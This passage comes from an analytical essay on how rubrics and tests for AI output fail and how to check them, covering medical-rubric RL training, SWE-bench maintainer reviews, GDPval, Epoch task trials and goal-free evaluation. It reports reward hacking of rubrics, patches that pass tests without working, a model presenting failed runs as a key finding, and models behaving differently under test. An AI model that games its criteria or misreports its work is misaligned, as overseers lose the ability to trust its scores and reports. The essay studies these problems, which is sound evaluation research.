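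| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Points added up, plus one new criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, plus the new criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. This is good evidence that additive scoring caused some of the loss, since the wording of the criteria stayed the same. The study's own method, ProRubric, recovered 10.8 points by also rewriting each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a *failure clause*, such as one failing any answer that delays urgent care.

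But the study's summary goes too far in saying that "the medical criteria are not to blame." Adding one criterion recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping. It required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The researchers left it out of their method because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. That is a fair reason not to claim credit for the gain, but it also means the original rubrics lacked something physicians cared about. The failure clauses are also partly new criteria.

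Additive scoring rewards the model for collecting easy points, and without the missing criterion, it loses no points for burying the important advice under them. Making both changes recovered 17.1 points, or about 61% of the loss. The remaining loss may occur because the rubric still adds up points across groups, so the model can still gain points by writing more.

The study is less convincing in ruling out length as a cause. Halving the maximum length shortened the answers by 42% but brought little benefit. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this doesn't show what would happen at equal length.

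### Did the answers really get worse?

One objection to both studies is that AI judges also decided what counted as a good answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, and each member agreed with the experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. The comparison covered only whether answers met individual criteria. No experts compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, so the 78.4% figure was not directly checked by humans.

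*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has stronger evidence because physicians wrote the criteria behind its appropriateness score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slightly worse than the average physician at applying them, with a balanced F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.65, and was weakest at judging whether answers had the right level of detail for the request. Appropriateness also fell when two other AI judges scored the answers. One measured a loss of 8.2 points instead of 28.1, but it came from the same family as the judge used in training and may have missed the same problems. It is therefore fairly certain that appropriateness fell, but unclear by how much.

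Training did much less harm to scores on exams with fixed answers, which avoid this problem. The 4B model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, and a larger version's accuracy barely changed. The models apparently had about as much medical knowledge as before but had become worse at giving patients the information that mattered.

The harm also varied by subject. The study trained a separate model for each of four subjects and scored its answers on four general criteria, including whether they dealt with the main request first and avoided repetition. Two AI judges also compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric.

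| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Training on a rubric clearly improved the writing. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. In dialogue, the answers became more repetitive, but both judges still preferred them overall.

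The judges' disagreement about science is more troubling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the trained model's longer answers, even though it marked nearly all of them as repetitive when asked separately. GPT-5.6-luna nearly always chose the shorter ones. A researcher who needs a full survey and a student who wants one explanation might disagree in the same way. We can't tell whether training made the answers worse without knowing who they are for.

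### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. One AI model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France and then places it in Asia. A second model confirms that the defect is serious. A third revises the rubric to catch it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

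The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. They were hardly longer, with the average number of criteria on one test rising from 4.4 to 4.7. Writing a full bad answer was important, because asking the model to describe possible defects instead raised accuracy to only 71.7%.

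The researchers then trained three small models on each kind of rubric. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that adjusted for length or style. The prompts were general chatbot requests, so the method may not work as well on medical rubrics with 30 criteria. If the model that confirms defects misjudges what is bad, its mistake becomes part of the rubric.

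### Changing the criteria during training

A model may learn to exploit gaps in the criteria that no attacker found beforehand. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* addresses this with a method that compares pairs of answers during training and turns their differences into new criteria. On tests that included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone.

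MetaRubric instead rewords criteria between stages of training and gives more weight to the kinds the model keeps failing. It also gives credit only for content present in the answer and supported by evidence. Fan and Yoon tested it on PubMedQA, where each medical research question has a fixed answer of yes, no or maybe, so accuracy can be measured without an AI judge. Accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with the standard training method and a fixed judge. But the best of three other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric, and Fan and Yoon trained each model only once. So most of the improvement on this test may not depend on revising the rubric.

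A new model trained from the beginning on the final, revised rubric scored 9.0 on the harder HealthBench questions, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training with a fixed rubric. If the difference isn't chance, the final rubric suited the mistakes a model makes late in training and was a poor guide for a new one. A rubric improved during one training run may therefore be of little use in the next.

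### Ignoring some criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* uses a much simpler method. At each step, the program ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria and grades every answer to a prompt on the same remaining ones. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many ways scores well on almost any subset of the criteria.

On ResearchQA, a test of science questions, ignoring half of the criteria raised the 8B model's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The gain on the harder HealthBench questions was at most 3 points across three model sizes. Ignoring 60% was slightly worse than ignoring none. Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and the program ignores each with a 50% chance, it ignores all three only one time in eight. Ignoring them as a group raises that to one time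 in two, which improved the results further.

Random omission slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The 8B model's ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without omission. In medicine, the peaks were almost the same, at 31.5% and 31.2%, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have done about as well without omission. The method also can't supply anything the author left out, so no selection from the four criteria for the appeal letter would include the deadline.

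### Limiting the training

Developers can also limit how far training moves the model by reducing the reward as its answers become less like the original model's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that with additive scoring, a penalty large enough to restore appropriateness also prevented most of the gain in coverage. Combining a moderate penalty with the rewritten groups resulted in appropriateness of 48.0 and coverage of 30.5, so the model kept most of the coverage gain from additive scoring and lost only 6 points of appropriateness instead of 28.

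In the same study, a model trained to imitate about 26,000 existing answers, each the one with the highest rubric score out of six, avoided the loss altogether. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, and its HealthBench score also improved. Choosing among six finished answers gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do. The quality of the copied answers may also explain much of the gain. However, imitation reduced accuracy on MedQA by 5.7 points, and a larger model trained the same way lost 12 points on GPQA.

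## Testing criteria against evidence from outside them

A rubric's score may keep rising as the answers get worse, so a developer who wants to stop training before that happens needs a warning from outside the rubric. Someone checking criteria can ask the work's intended users what they think of it, find out what happened to people who relied on it, ask someone who hasn't seen the criteria to examine it, or look for individual cases that the score gets plainly wrong.

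### Asking the people who would use the work

A *holistic judgment* is a verdict on work as a whole, made without a list of criteria. If users reject much of the work that meets the criteria, the criteria probably leave out something users care about.

Software is a good place to test criteria against outside evidence, because its criteria are often programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI system writes a change to fix each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. Each test is in effect a criterion, and the grader applies it with almost perfect reliability, so if people reject a change that passed, the grader is unlikely to have misapplied a test.

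METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had such changes reviewed by the projects' maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept. In results from March 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 problems. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change, and METR assumed that they would reject any that failed the tests.

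They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI-written changes by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, maintainers accepted AI-written changes at an average rate 24.2 points below the tests' pass rate. Without the scaling, the gap was 34.9 points. If $a$ is the average pass rate and $m$ is the average acceptance rate, then

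$$a - m = 34.9 \qquad a - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2$$

These give an $a$ of about 58% and an $m$ of about 23%, which the scaling raises to 33%.

Without the human-written changes, a reader would blame the AI systems for rejections that human work also gets. But with only 47 of these changes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such work could reasonably be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and the published margin of error does not include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, so it is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is.

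METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automated checks and may have recognised the human-written changes. But they were told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what AI can do now.

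METR's *Research Update* describes a smaller study from August 2025 that shows more clearly what tests miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 problems from two other open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none acceptable without more work.

| Problem with the change | 11 that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
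| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests were much more likely to work, but hardly better in any other respect. Four changes are far too few for reliable percentages, but the pattern makes sense because the tests checked only what the code did. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. Such a change could save a maintainer time and still be unacceptable as it stood. Both projects are large and have strict standards, and a small company might have been happy with less documentation.

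### Comparing work without knowing who did it

The maintainers rejected many previously accepted changes, which shows the main weakness of holistic judgment. People differ in taste and strictness, and may also judge work differently if they know a machine produced it.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tried to limit these problems in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work. They took 220 tasks from 44 occupations and gave experts in each occupation two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank, at least one of them by a human professional. They used expert rankings because the tasks were hard to grade automatically, and because experts care about structure, style and relevance as well as correctness. Ranking also keeps an expert's strictness from counting against only some of the work. Removing the labels prevents experts from favouring a piece just because it is labelled as human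 work.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts might also have favoured attractive work. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with 47.6% of its work judged at least as good as the professional's. It did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. The experts had to explain their choices, so a reader can at least see whether they were rewarding substance or looks.

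Experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons. Suppose that one of two pieces really is better and that each expert independently picks it with probability $q$. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives a $q$ of about 0.82, and a majority of three such experts would be right 92% of the time. The calculation assumes there is a right answer. If two experts want different things from a report, more votes will only show which preference is more common.

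Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader to judge as the experts did, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The grader could make their method cheaper, but it couldn't provide independent evidence that the experts were right.

Results also depend on the kind of work chosen. Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index compares AI work with a professional's, but it uses freelance projects such as animation, architecture and computer-aided design, and the test is whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* succeeded on 15.8% of projects, even though it used Claude Fable 5, a much newer model than those in GDPval. Neither this figure nor GDPval's shows how often people find AI work good enough in general.

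### When a benchmark and an employer disagree

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark results into one index, also has models attempt its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, which had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had one attempt, no human help and about the same context as a new employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee.

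*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 had just scored a record 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. When Epoch graded the two models' work by hand, their scores were 17 points apart.

| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Epoch's own tasks |
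|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index but did not improve on Epoch's tasks. An employer comparing the November models' index scores would have had no reason to prefer either.

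The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because a few tasks can change it a lot. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, so the 17-point gap would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Fable 5.2 would probably still be better at this work, but perhaps not by much.

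Epoch's graders worked from a list of requirements, so their hand grading isn't a holistic judgment either. It is better seen as a comparison between general criteria and those of one employer who would have to use the results. Epoch's list could have gaps too, and work can score a high percentage despite a vital failure. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the October tasks if a person had submitted them.

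### Following what happens afterwards

People can approve of work that later harms them, so another way to test criteria is to look at what happens to those who rely on the work. The hospital measure for discharge instructions failed this kind of check because higher scores weren't associated with fewer readmissions.

A comparison like that can mislead, because hospitals also differ in how sick their patients are. Random assignment avoids the problem. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that they took about 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so a survey of their opinions would have given the wrong answer. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a good reason not to treat users' satisfaction as an outcome.

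It also helps to explain why a benchmark score can be a poor guide to usefulness. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems without help. METR suggests that its later findings about maintainers make the slowdown slightly less surprising. If developers have to repair changes that pass the tests, they can lose the time they hoped to save. This explanation is plausible, but the trial wasn't designed to test it.

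Someone could check the rubric for appeal letters in the same way, by randomly giving half of the people who ask for help a system trained on the old rubric and the other half one trained on a revised rubric. Suppose 4% of the first group and 2% of the second would miss their deadline. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

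$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\,(0.0384 + 0.0196)}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}140$$

people. A busy advice service might manage that in a few months, but a law firm that drafts 50 supply contracts a year could not. It would also have to wait for something to go wrong, and by the time a court had interpreted the clauses, nobody would still be using the same AI system.

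Outcomes need interpreting as well. A council may reject an excellent letter because the woman's claim is weak. If researchers count only successful appeals, they will miss the harm to someone who won after disclosing an illness she wanted to keep private. The easiest outcomes to count can become proxies for what matters, and a system trained to increase the number of successful appeals might learn to discourage people with difficult cases from appealing.

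### Evaluating without the stated goals

Researchers who follow outcomes still have to choose which to record, and they tend to choose the ones the work was supposed to affect. In 1972, Scriven proposed a remedy he called *goal-free evaluation*. The evaluator avoids learning what a programme's staff are trying to achieve, looks for everything the programme does, and compares those effects with the needs of the people it affects.

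Scriven thought that knowing the goals gave evaluators tunnel vision. An evaluator who knows that a reading scheme aims to improve spelling will measure spelling, and may not notice that the children have stopped borrowing library books. Calling that result a "side effect" already ranks it below spelling, though it may matter more to the children.

For a rubric, this means not showing the reader the criteria. Suppose a housing adviser sees only the woman's message, the council's decision and the AI system's reply, and has to say what would happen if she followed the advice. The adviser would have good reason to check the dates. An adviser who first read the four criteria might instead spend the time checking the reference number and the length of the letter. The adviser still needs to know that the woman wants her benefit back, but the rubric author's idea of a good letter might be a distraction.

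The adviser can't forget the rubric after reading it, so it would make sense to get a few goal-free opinions first, then show the same people the rubric and ask which of their complaints it covers. Even inattentive readers could be useful. If each of five readers independently has a 40% chance of noticing the deadline, the chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

None of the studies of AI work described so far used a fully goal-free design. In the training experiments, the judges without a rubric still had instructions about things like conciseness. METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed an automated grader, which may have made the maintainers less likely to look for faults in how the code worked. If so, the true gap could be larger than 24 points.

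Critics objected early on that an evaluator who ignores the programme's goals will just substitute personal ones. Scriven answered that the standard should be the needs of the people affected, but somebody has to identify those needs, and two housing advisers might identify them differently. Goal-free readers will also complain about things the author left out for good reasons. For instance, they may want the reply to discuss the woman's chances in court when she has asked only for a letter. Such readers are therefore better at suggesting missing criteria than at deciding which ones to add.

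### Looking for plain mistakes

A reviewer can sometimes use one example to show that criteria are wrong. If a reply passes but would plainly make the woman lose her appeal, the rubric is missing something, and the reviewer can see that without an average score or a theory of good advice. The same applies if a plainly good reply fails.

Several of the changes that the maintainers rejected are examples of the first kind. Some passed every test without properly fixing the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Accepting these changes is a more serious failure of the tests than accepting untidy code, because the tests were supposed to check that the code worked. METR recorded the main reason for each rejection, so someone improving the tests could start with the changes that didn't work and leave style until later.

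In another example, from Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. A criterion such as "reports at least one clear finding" would have rewarded this. Hong and colleagues could tell that the finding was worthless because they knew how such an experiment should work.

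Good work that fails the criteria is easier to overlook than bad work that passes. An advice service normally sends out only the replies that pass, so users can complain about bad advice but never see the good advice that was rejected. Someone has to read the rejected replies to find it. Walter and colleagues did this with the cases that had failed the cancer screening audit, many of which were refusals.

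METR also checked some changes that failed the tests, because its calculation assumed that maintainers would never accept one. The maintainers reviewed 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one problem. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the true rate could still be as high as about 16% (at 95% confidence) even if the 27 problems were a random sample, which they weren't.

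The main weakness of this approach is that it can't show how common a fault is. A reviewer who searches for bad work that passes will usually find some, particularly if an AI model is writing answers to exploit the rubric. Ten such examples could come from a hundred replies or a million. To estimate the rate, the reviewer also needs a random sample of passes and another of failures.

People can also disagree about whether work is plainly good or bad. Few would defend advice that causes someone to miss an appeal deadline, but Judges McLaughlin and Cardozo disagreed about whether a house with the wrong brand of pipe was good work. This method is most useful for catching blatant failures, so criteria that pass may still be wrong in ways that take an expert, or several years, to notice.

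### Why trust the other standard?

A defender of the rubric can object that each of these checks relies on another standard that could also be wrong. The maintainers may be fussy, the researchers may follow the wrong outcome, and the goal-free reader may misunderstand what the woman needs. Their judgments would then seem to need checking against something else, just as the rubric does.

That is true, but a check can provide evidence without being right every time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rubric has a serious gap. Three checks each have a 70% chance of raising an alarm if the gap exists and a 20% chance of raising a false one if it doesn't. If their mistakes are independent, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a gap after each result:

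| Checks that raise an alarm | Chance of a serious gap |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 1% |
| One | 11% |
| Two | 53% |
| All three | 91% |

If two of the three checks indicate a gap and the third doesn't, the chance that there is a gap rises from 20% to 53%. If only one does, the chance falls to 11%, because the other two would probably have found a real gap. None of the three is reliable enough to settle the matter alone.

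Most of this depends on the checks being independent. If the same housing adviser gives the overall opinion, does the goal-free reading and picks out the bad examples, three alarms may be one opinion counted three times. In that case, they would raise the chance of a gap only to 47%, the same as a single alarm would. Outcomes are especially useful here because they don't depend on the adviser's opinion, as long as the adviser doesn't also classify them.

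Knowing which checks conflict also helps. If advisers approve of the replies but many appeals arrive late, the advisers and the rubric's author may both have assumed that people would notice the deadline themselves. If the advisers object to replies that lead to as many successful appeals as others do, they may be fussy about wording, or they may have noticed harm that the appeal results can't show, such as the disclosure of a private illness. The author can find out by reading those replies and asking the people who received them.

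## Who checks the criteria, and whether AI can

A housing adviser who checks the rubric for appeal letters needs some idea of what makes a rubric good. The adviser might ask whether each criterion affects the result of an appeal. Somebody could object that this test ignores the woman's privacy, and whoever settles that objection will need a standard too. If every check on criteria relies on further criteria, it seems nobody can finish checking.

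Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic, made the same argument about truth. To settle a dispute we need an accepted criterion, but people dispute which criterion to accept. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described two ways to begin. "Methodists" start with a criterion and use it to judge cases, while "particularists" start with cases they are sure about and work out criteria from them. Chisholm was a particularist, but he admitted that this assumes what the sceptic questions. A reviewer who rejects a rubric because it passed a reply that would lose the woman her appeal is also a particularist.

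### Where checking can stop

Checks on criteria usually stop at expert judgment. Experts know facts that others don't, but their judgments can conflict. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) graded physicians' answers to HealthBench questions against criteria written by physicians, and the answers earned only about 37% of the available points on average. The figure is approximate because a small AI model did the grading. Still, either the answers were often incomplete or the criteria asked for more than a good answer needs, and we can't tell which by deferring to experts, since physicians wrote both.

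Somebody has to decide which outcomes count, even if outcomes are the final check on criteria, as others would have it. A reviewer who counted only deaths would have seen no harm in the rush to give antibiotics for pneumonia.

A third answer is to ask the people affected whether they accept the criteria. Their consent has an authority that expertise lacks, because they will live with the results. However, the woman could read the four criteria for her letter and accept them all without noticing that the deadline is missing from them. People affected by the same criteria may also disagree, and any way of combining their answers is another criterion. A majority of tenants might approve a rubric that works badly for the few who struggle to read English.

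The remaining answer is to stop looking for a final check and use different kinds of evidence to correct one another, as in reflective equilibrium. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others. The main objection to reflective equilibrium, that everyone involved may share the same prejudices, applies here too.

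Mutual correction seems the best of the four, partly because it can use the other three. It also makes the regress less of a problem, because a reviewer needs some reason to doubt a criterion before re-examining it, and the mere possibility of another check isn't much of a reason.

In practice, people stop checking a rubric when another review would cost more than it is likely to save. Suppose a rubric has a 20% chance of a serious gap that would do £50,000 of harm. Each review costs £2,000 and catches 70% of the gaps that earlier reviews missed. The first review prevents an expected £7,000 of harm (0.2 × 0.7 × £50,000), the second £2,100 and the third £630, so it makes sense to review twice but not three times. This assumes that someone can put a price on harms such as losing a home, and that person may not be the one who would be harmed.

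That is a question about *standing*, the right to decide what the criteria should be. It differs from *competence*, the ability to find out whether they are adequate. A housing adviser is more likely than the woman to know that a late appeal will fail, but only the woman can decide whether a stronger appeal is worth revealing her illness to the council. In Stufflebeam's example, the education experts probably knew more than the migrants about teaching children to read, but that gave them no special right to decide what the schooling was for.

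### AI as an author of criteria

Most research on whether AI can do this work concerns its competence. Dhole had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, write rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions, then compared them with the physicians' rubrics. The model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of the criteria it wrote matched none of theirs. When Dhole showed the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions before it wrote its own, the figures fell to 41% and 42%.

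These figures probably overstate the problem. A criterion counted as missed if its similarity to every criterion the model wrote was below 0.2. Similarity averaged about 0.5 when an AI judge compared the criteria's meaning, but only about 0.2 when a formula compared their wording. The threshold therefore almost certainly applied to the wording score, so a criterion could count as missed because the model had phrased the same idea differently. With a threshold of 0.1, the model with examples missed only 2% of the criteria.

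Comparing the scores that the two kinds of rubric give to the same answers is more informative. The scores had a correlation of 0.43 without examples and 0.55 with them, so the model's rubrics were still a poor substitute for the physicians'.

In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians wrote 14 criteria, including specific advice like raising her hips if the umbilical cord came out first. Dhole points out that the model's ten criteria were shorter and more general.

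Five of the criteria also wrongly subtracted points for things a good answer should do. For example, an answer lost 5 points if it met the criterion "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". These five subtracted 17 points in total and the other five added 17, so an answer that met all ten would score zero. It could gain 5 points by suggesting that the woman manage complications at home without professional care.

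If this mistake was common, it would explain why the physicians' answers scored −0.04 on average under the model's rubrics and 0.37 under the physicians' own. A second model could easily catch the mistake, so the result is weak evidence of what a more careful AI system could do.

The physicians' rubric gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A model that matched the physicians perfectly would reproduce this apparent contradiction.

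Models can also write criteria without trying to match anyone else's. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had models define their own criteria for judging text and then apply them. The models wrote understandable criteria that suited the task, and each model applied its own criteria consistently. But scoring became less reliable on tasks that depended on factual knowledge, and different models' criteria often didn't agree. We would expect this pattern if each model had its own stable preferences, but it isn't evidence that those preferences are good.

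Chen and colleagues review other evidence that AI-written rubrics are worse than human-written ones. In a study of 1,147 pairs of answers, AI judges were 27% more accurate on average with human-written rubrics. The AI-written ones tended to reward format and length and neglect requirements that the request only implied, such as whether a plan was feasible or safe. In another study, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written from a simple prompt.

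Some of these failures may come from missing information instead of poor judgment. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a study of short exam answers, replaced human-written rubrics with AI-written ones and found that grading often got worse, most clearly on one set of new questions. The paper suggests the model didn't know the graders' conventions or what each question was meant to test. A new teacher with the same information would probably have had the same difficulty.

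A better test of a rubric is to see what happens when somebody acts on it. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) changed answers to HealthBench questions to raise or lower their scores on one rubric, then checked whether their scores on another changed too. Changes that lowered an answer's score on an AI-written rubric usually lowered it on the experts' rubric as well. But changes that raised the score on one rubric hardly affected the score on the other, whether they followed the AI-written rubric or the experts'. This held for all three models that wrote rubrics.

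Perhaps the two rubrics shared the obvious criteria, which most answers already met. A worsened answer would then fail criteria on both rubrics, while an improved one would mostly add things that only one rubric mentioned. Whatever the reason, AI-written rubrics look more useful for noticing when a system has got worse than as a target for training. Because the result was symmetric, the study also can't show which rubric's extra criteria were better.

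### The case for using AI anyway

The most pessimistic figures come from small or old models. Qwen3-14B is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Human-written rubrics are also a low bar. In Qi and colleagues' study, experts found missing requirements in more human-written rubrics than AI-written ones, though the samples were small.

AI can also improve its own first drafts of rubrics, as *RubricArmor* did by attacking and repairing them. *Rubricon* reports better rubrics without new human labels. According to Chen and colleagues, Qi and colleagues' automatic signals for finding faults in rubrics agreed with experts' labels with an F1 of up to 0.86. That was the best result among several faults, and models did much worse at noticing which rubrics were easy to game.

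The best argument for using AI to check criteria is that a critic can be useful without being trustworthy. Suppose a model lists 20 possible gaps in a rubric and only three are real. The model is wrong 85% of the time, but an adviser who spends two minutes on each gap can check the whole list in 40 minutes, so the model would still be well worth using. The adviser might never have thought of the deadline, but would recognise its importance as soon as the model mentioned it.

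For most work, the alternative to an AI check is probably no check. No advice service could convene a panel of experts for every letter, as HealthBench did for its conversations. *OASIS* (2026), an assessment platform, uses AI for roughly this kind of check. A model examines each section of a draft rubric and suggests changes, which human evaluators can accept, rewrite or send back with further instructions. The evaluators can also grade a sample with the draft before using it. Users can skip this stage, though, and are likely to do so when facing a deadline.

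*Rubricon* recommends that human experts always review its rubrics, and argues that this still takes far less time than writing them from scratch. If the experts first read some answers without seeing the rubric, as in goal-free evaluation, the review would be safer but would save less time.

### When all the reviewers miss the same thing

An AI critic's approval is harder to check than its objections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics for *R2-Write* (2026), a method for improving AI writing. To validate them, *R2-Write* had three AI judges apply them to 100 pieces of writing and reported that the judges gave similar scores. This agreement is evidence that the judges were reliable, but it doesn't show that the rubrics were good.

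Asking several models directly whether a rubric leaves anything out would be better, but their answers may not be independent. Suppose each model misses 40% of serious gaps. If their mistakes were independent, five models would all miss the same gap only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the time. But suppose every model misses the same 30% of gaps, perhaps because similar training has taught them all to overlook the same things, and each independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each model still misses 40% overall, but all five now miss a gap 30% of the time, and adding another hundred models would barely help.

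| Number of AI reviewers | All miss the gap, if independent | All miss the gap, if 30% are invisible to every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 5 | 1% | 30% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 30% |

Nobody knows how large this shared blind spot is, and the evidence is mixed. When Peng and colleagues had strong judges apply existing criteria, the judges' mistakes overlapped only modestly. Siro and colleagues also found that models' own criteria differed. But Chen and colleagues describe a common tendency to neglect unstated requirements, which is the kind of omission that matters most here. Some of the harmful repairs in *RubricCraft* also accepted a mistake that three different models had all made. Models probably notice different details but still share some important omissions.

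Human experts share blind spots too. Lawyers at different firms copied the pari passu clause for years without being able to explain it. So the argument favours reviewers who have learned from different sources and have different things to lose, rather than human reviewers as such. A single tenant who has missed a deadline may add a lot of that variety, while one model playing five experts adds very little.

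### Can AI evaluate values?

Better models might eventually overcome these problems of competence. There is another argument against automation that doesn't depend on how good the models are:

1. A judge can check whether work breaks a rule by comparing the work with the rule.
2. No similar standard exists for deciding what the rule ought to protect, apart from what people value and would accept on reflection.
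3. An AI system asked to decide this must either predict what people would accept or rely on a view of its own.
4. A prediction needs checking against what people actually accept, and the system's own view has no authority over them.
5. Therefore, AI can help people decide what criteria should protect, but can't complete the decision for them.

The argument is most convincing where a criterion concerns somebody's experience. Whether a patient can bear taking 19 doses of medicine a day depends on what living that way is like for her. An AI system may predict her answer very well, perhaps better than her doctor can, but the prediction would be wrong if she disagreed. The second step is more doubtful. Some philosophers believe moral facts exist independently of what anyone accepts, and a system with good enough moral judgment might identify them more reliably than people do, but people would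 still have to decide whether to believe the system.

A more practical objection is that people already delegate questions of value. Courts decide what counts as reasonable, and officials use discretion in cases the rules don't cover. We don't usually demand proof that officials have perfect values, as long as they behave predictably and we have a way to appeal and correct mistakes. If an AI system met the same conditions, refusing to delegate anything to it would seem arbitrary.

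This objection defeats a ban on all delegation, but it supports the idea that people must keep the final say, because an official's discretion comes from somebody entitled to grant and revoke it. Predictability may also be hard to establish, since a model that behaves differently when a case looks like a test could pass every trial and then apply other standards to real cases. The woman could reasonably let an AI system decide how formal her letter should be, because she would see the result and could change it. Letting the system decide whether to disclose her illness is different, since she can't take back what the council has read.

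### How institutions choose the checkers

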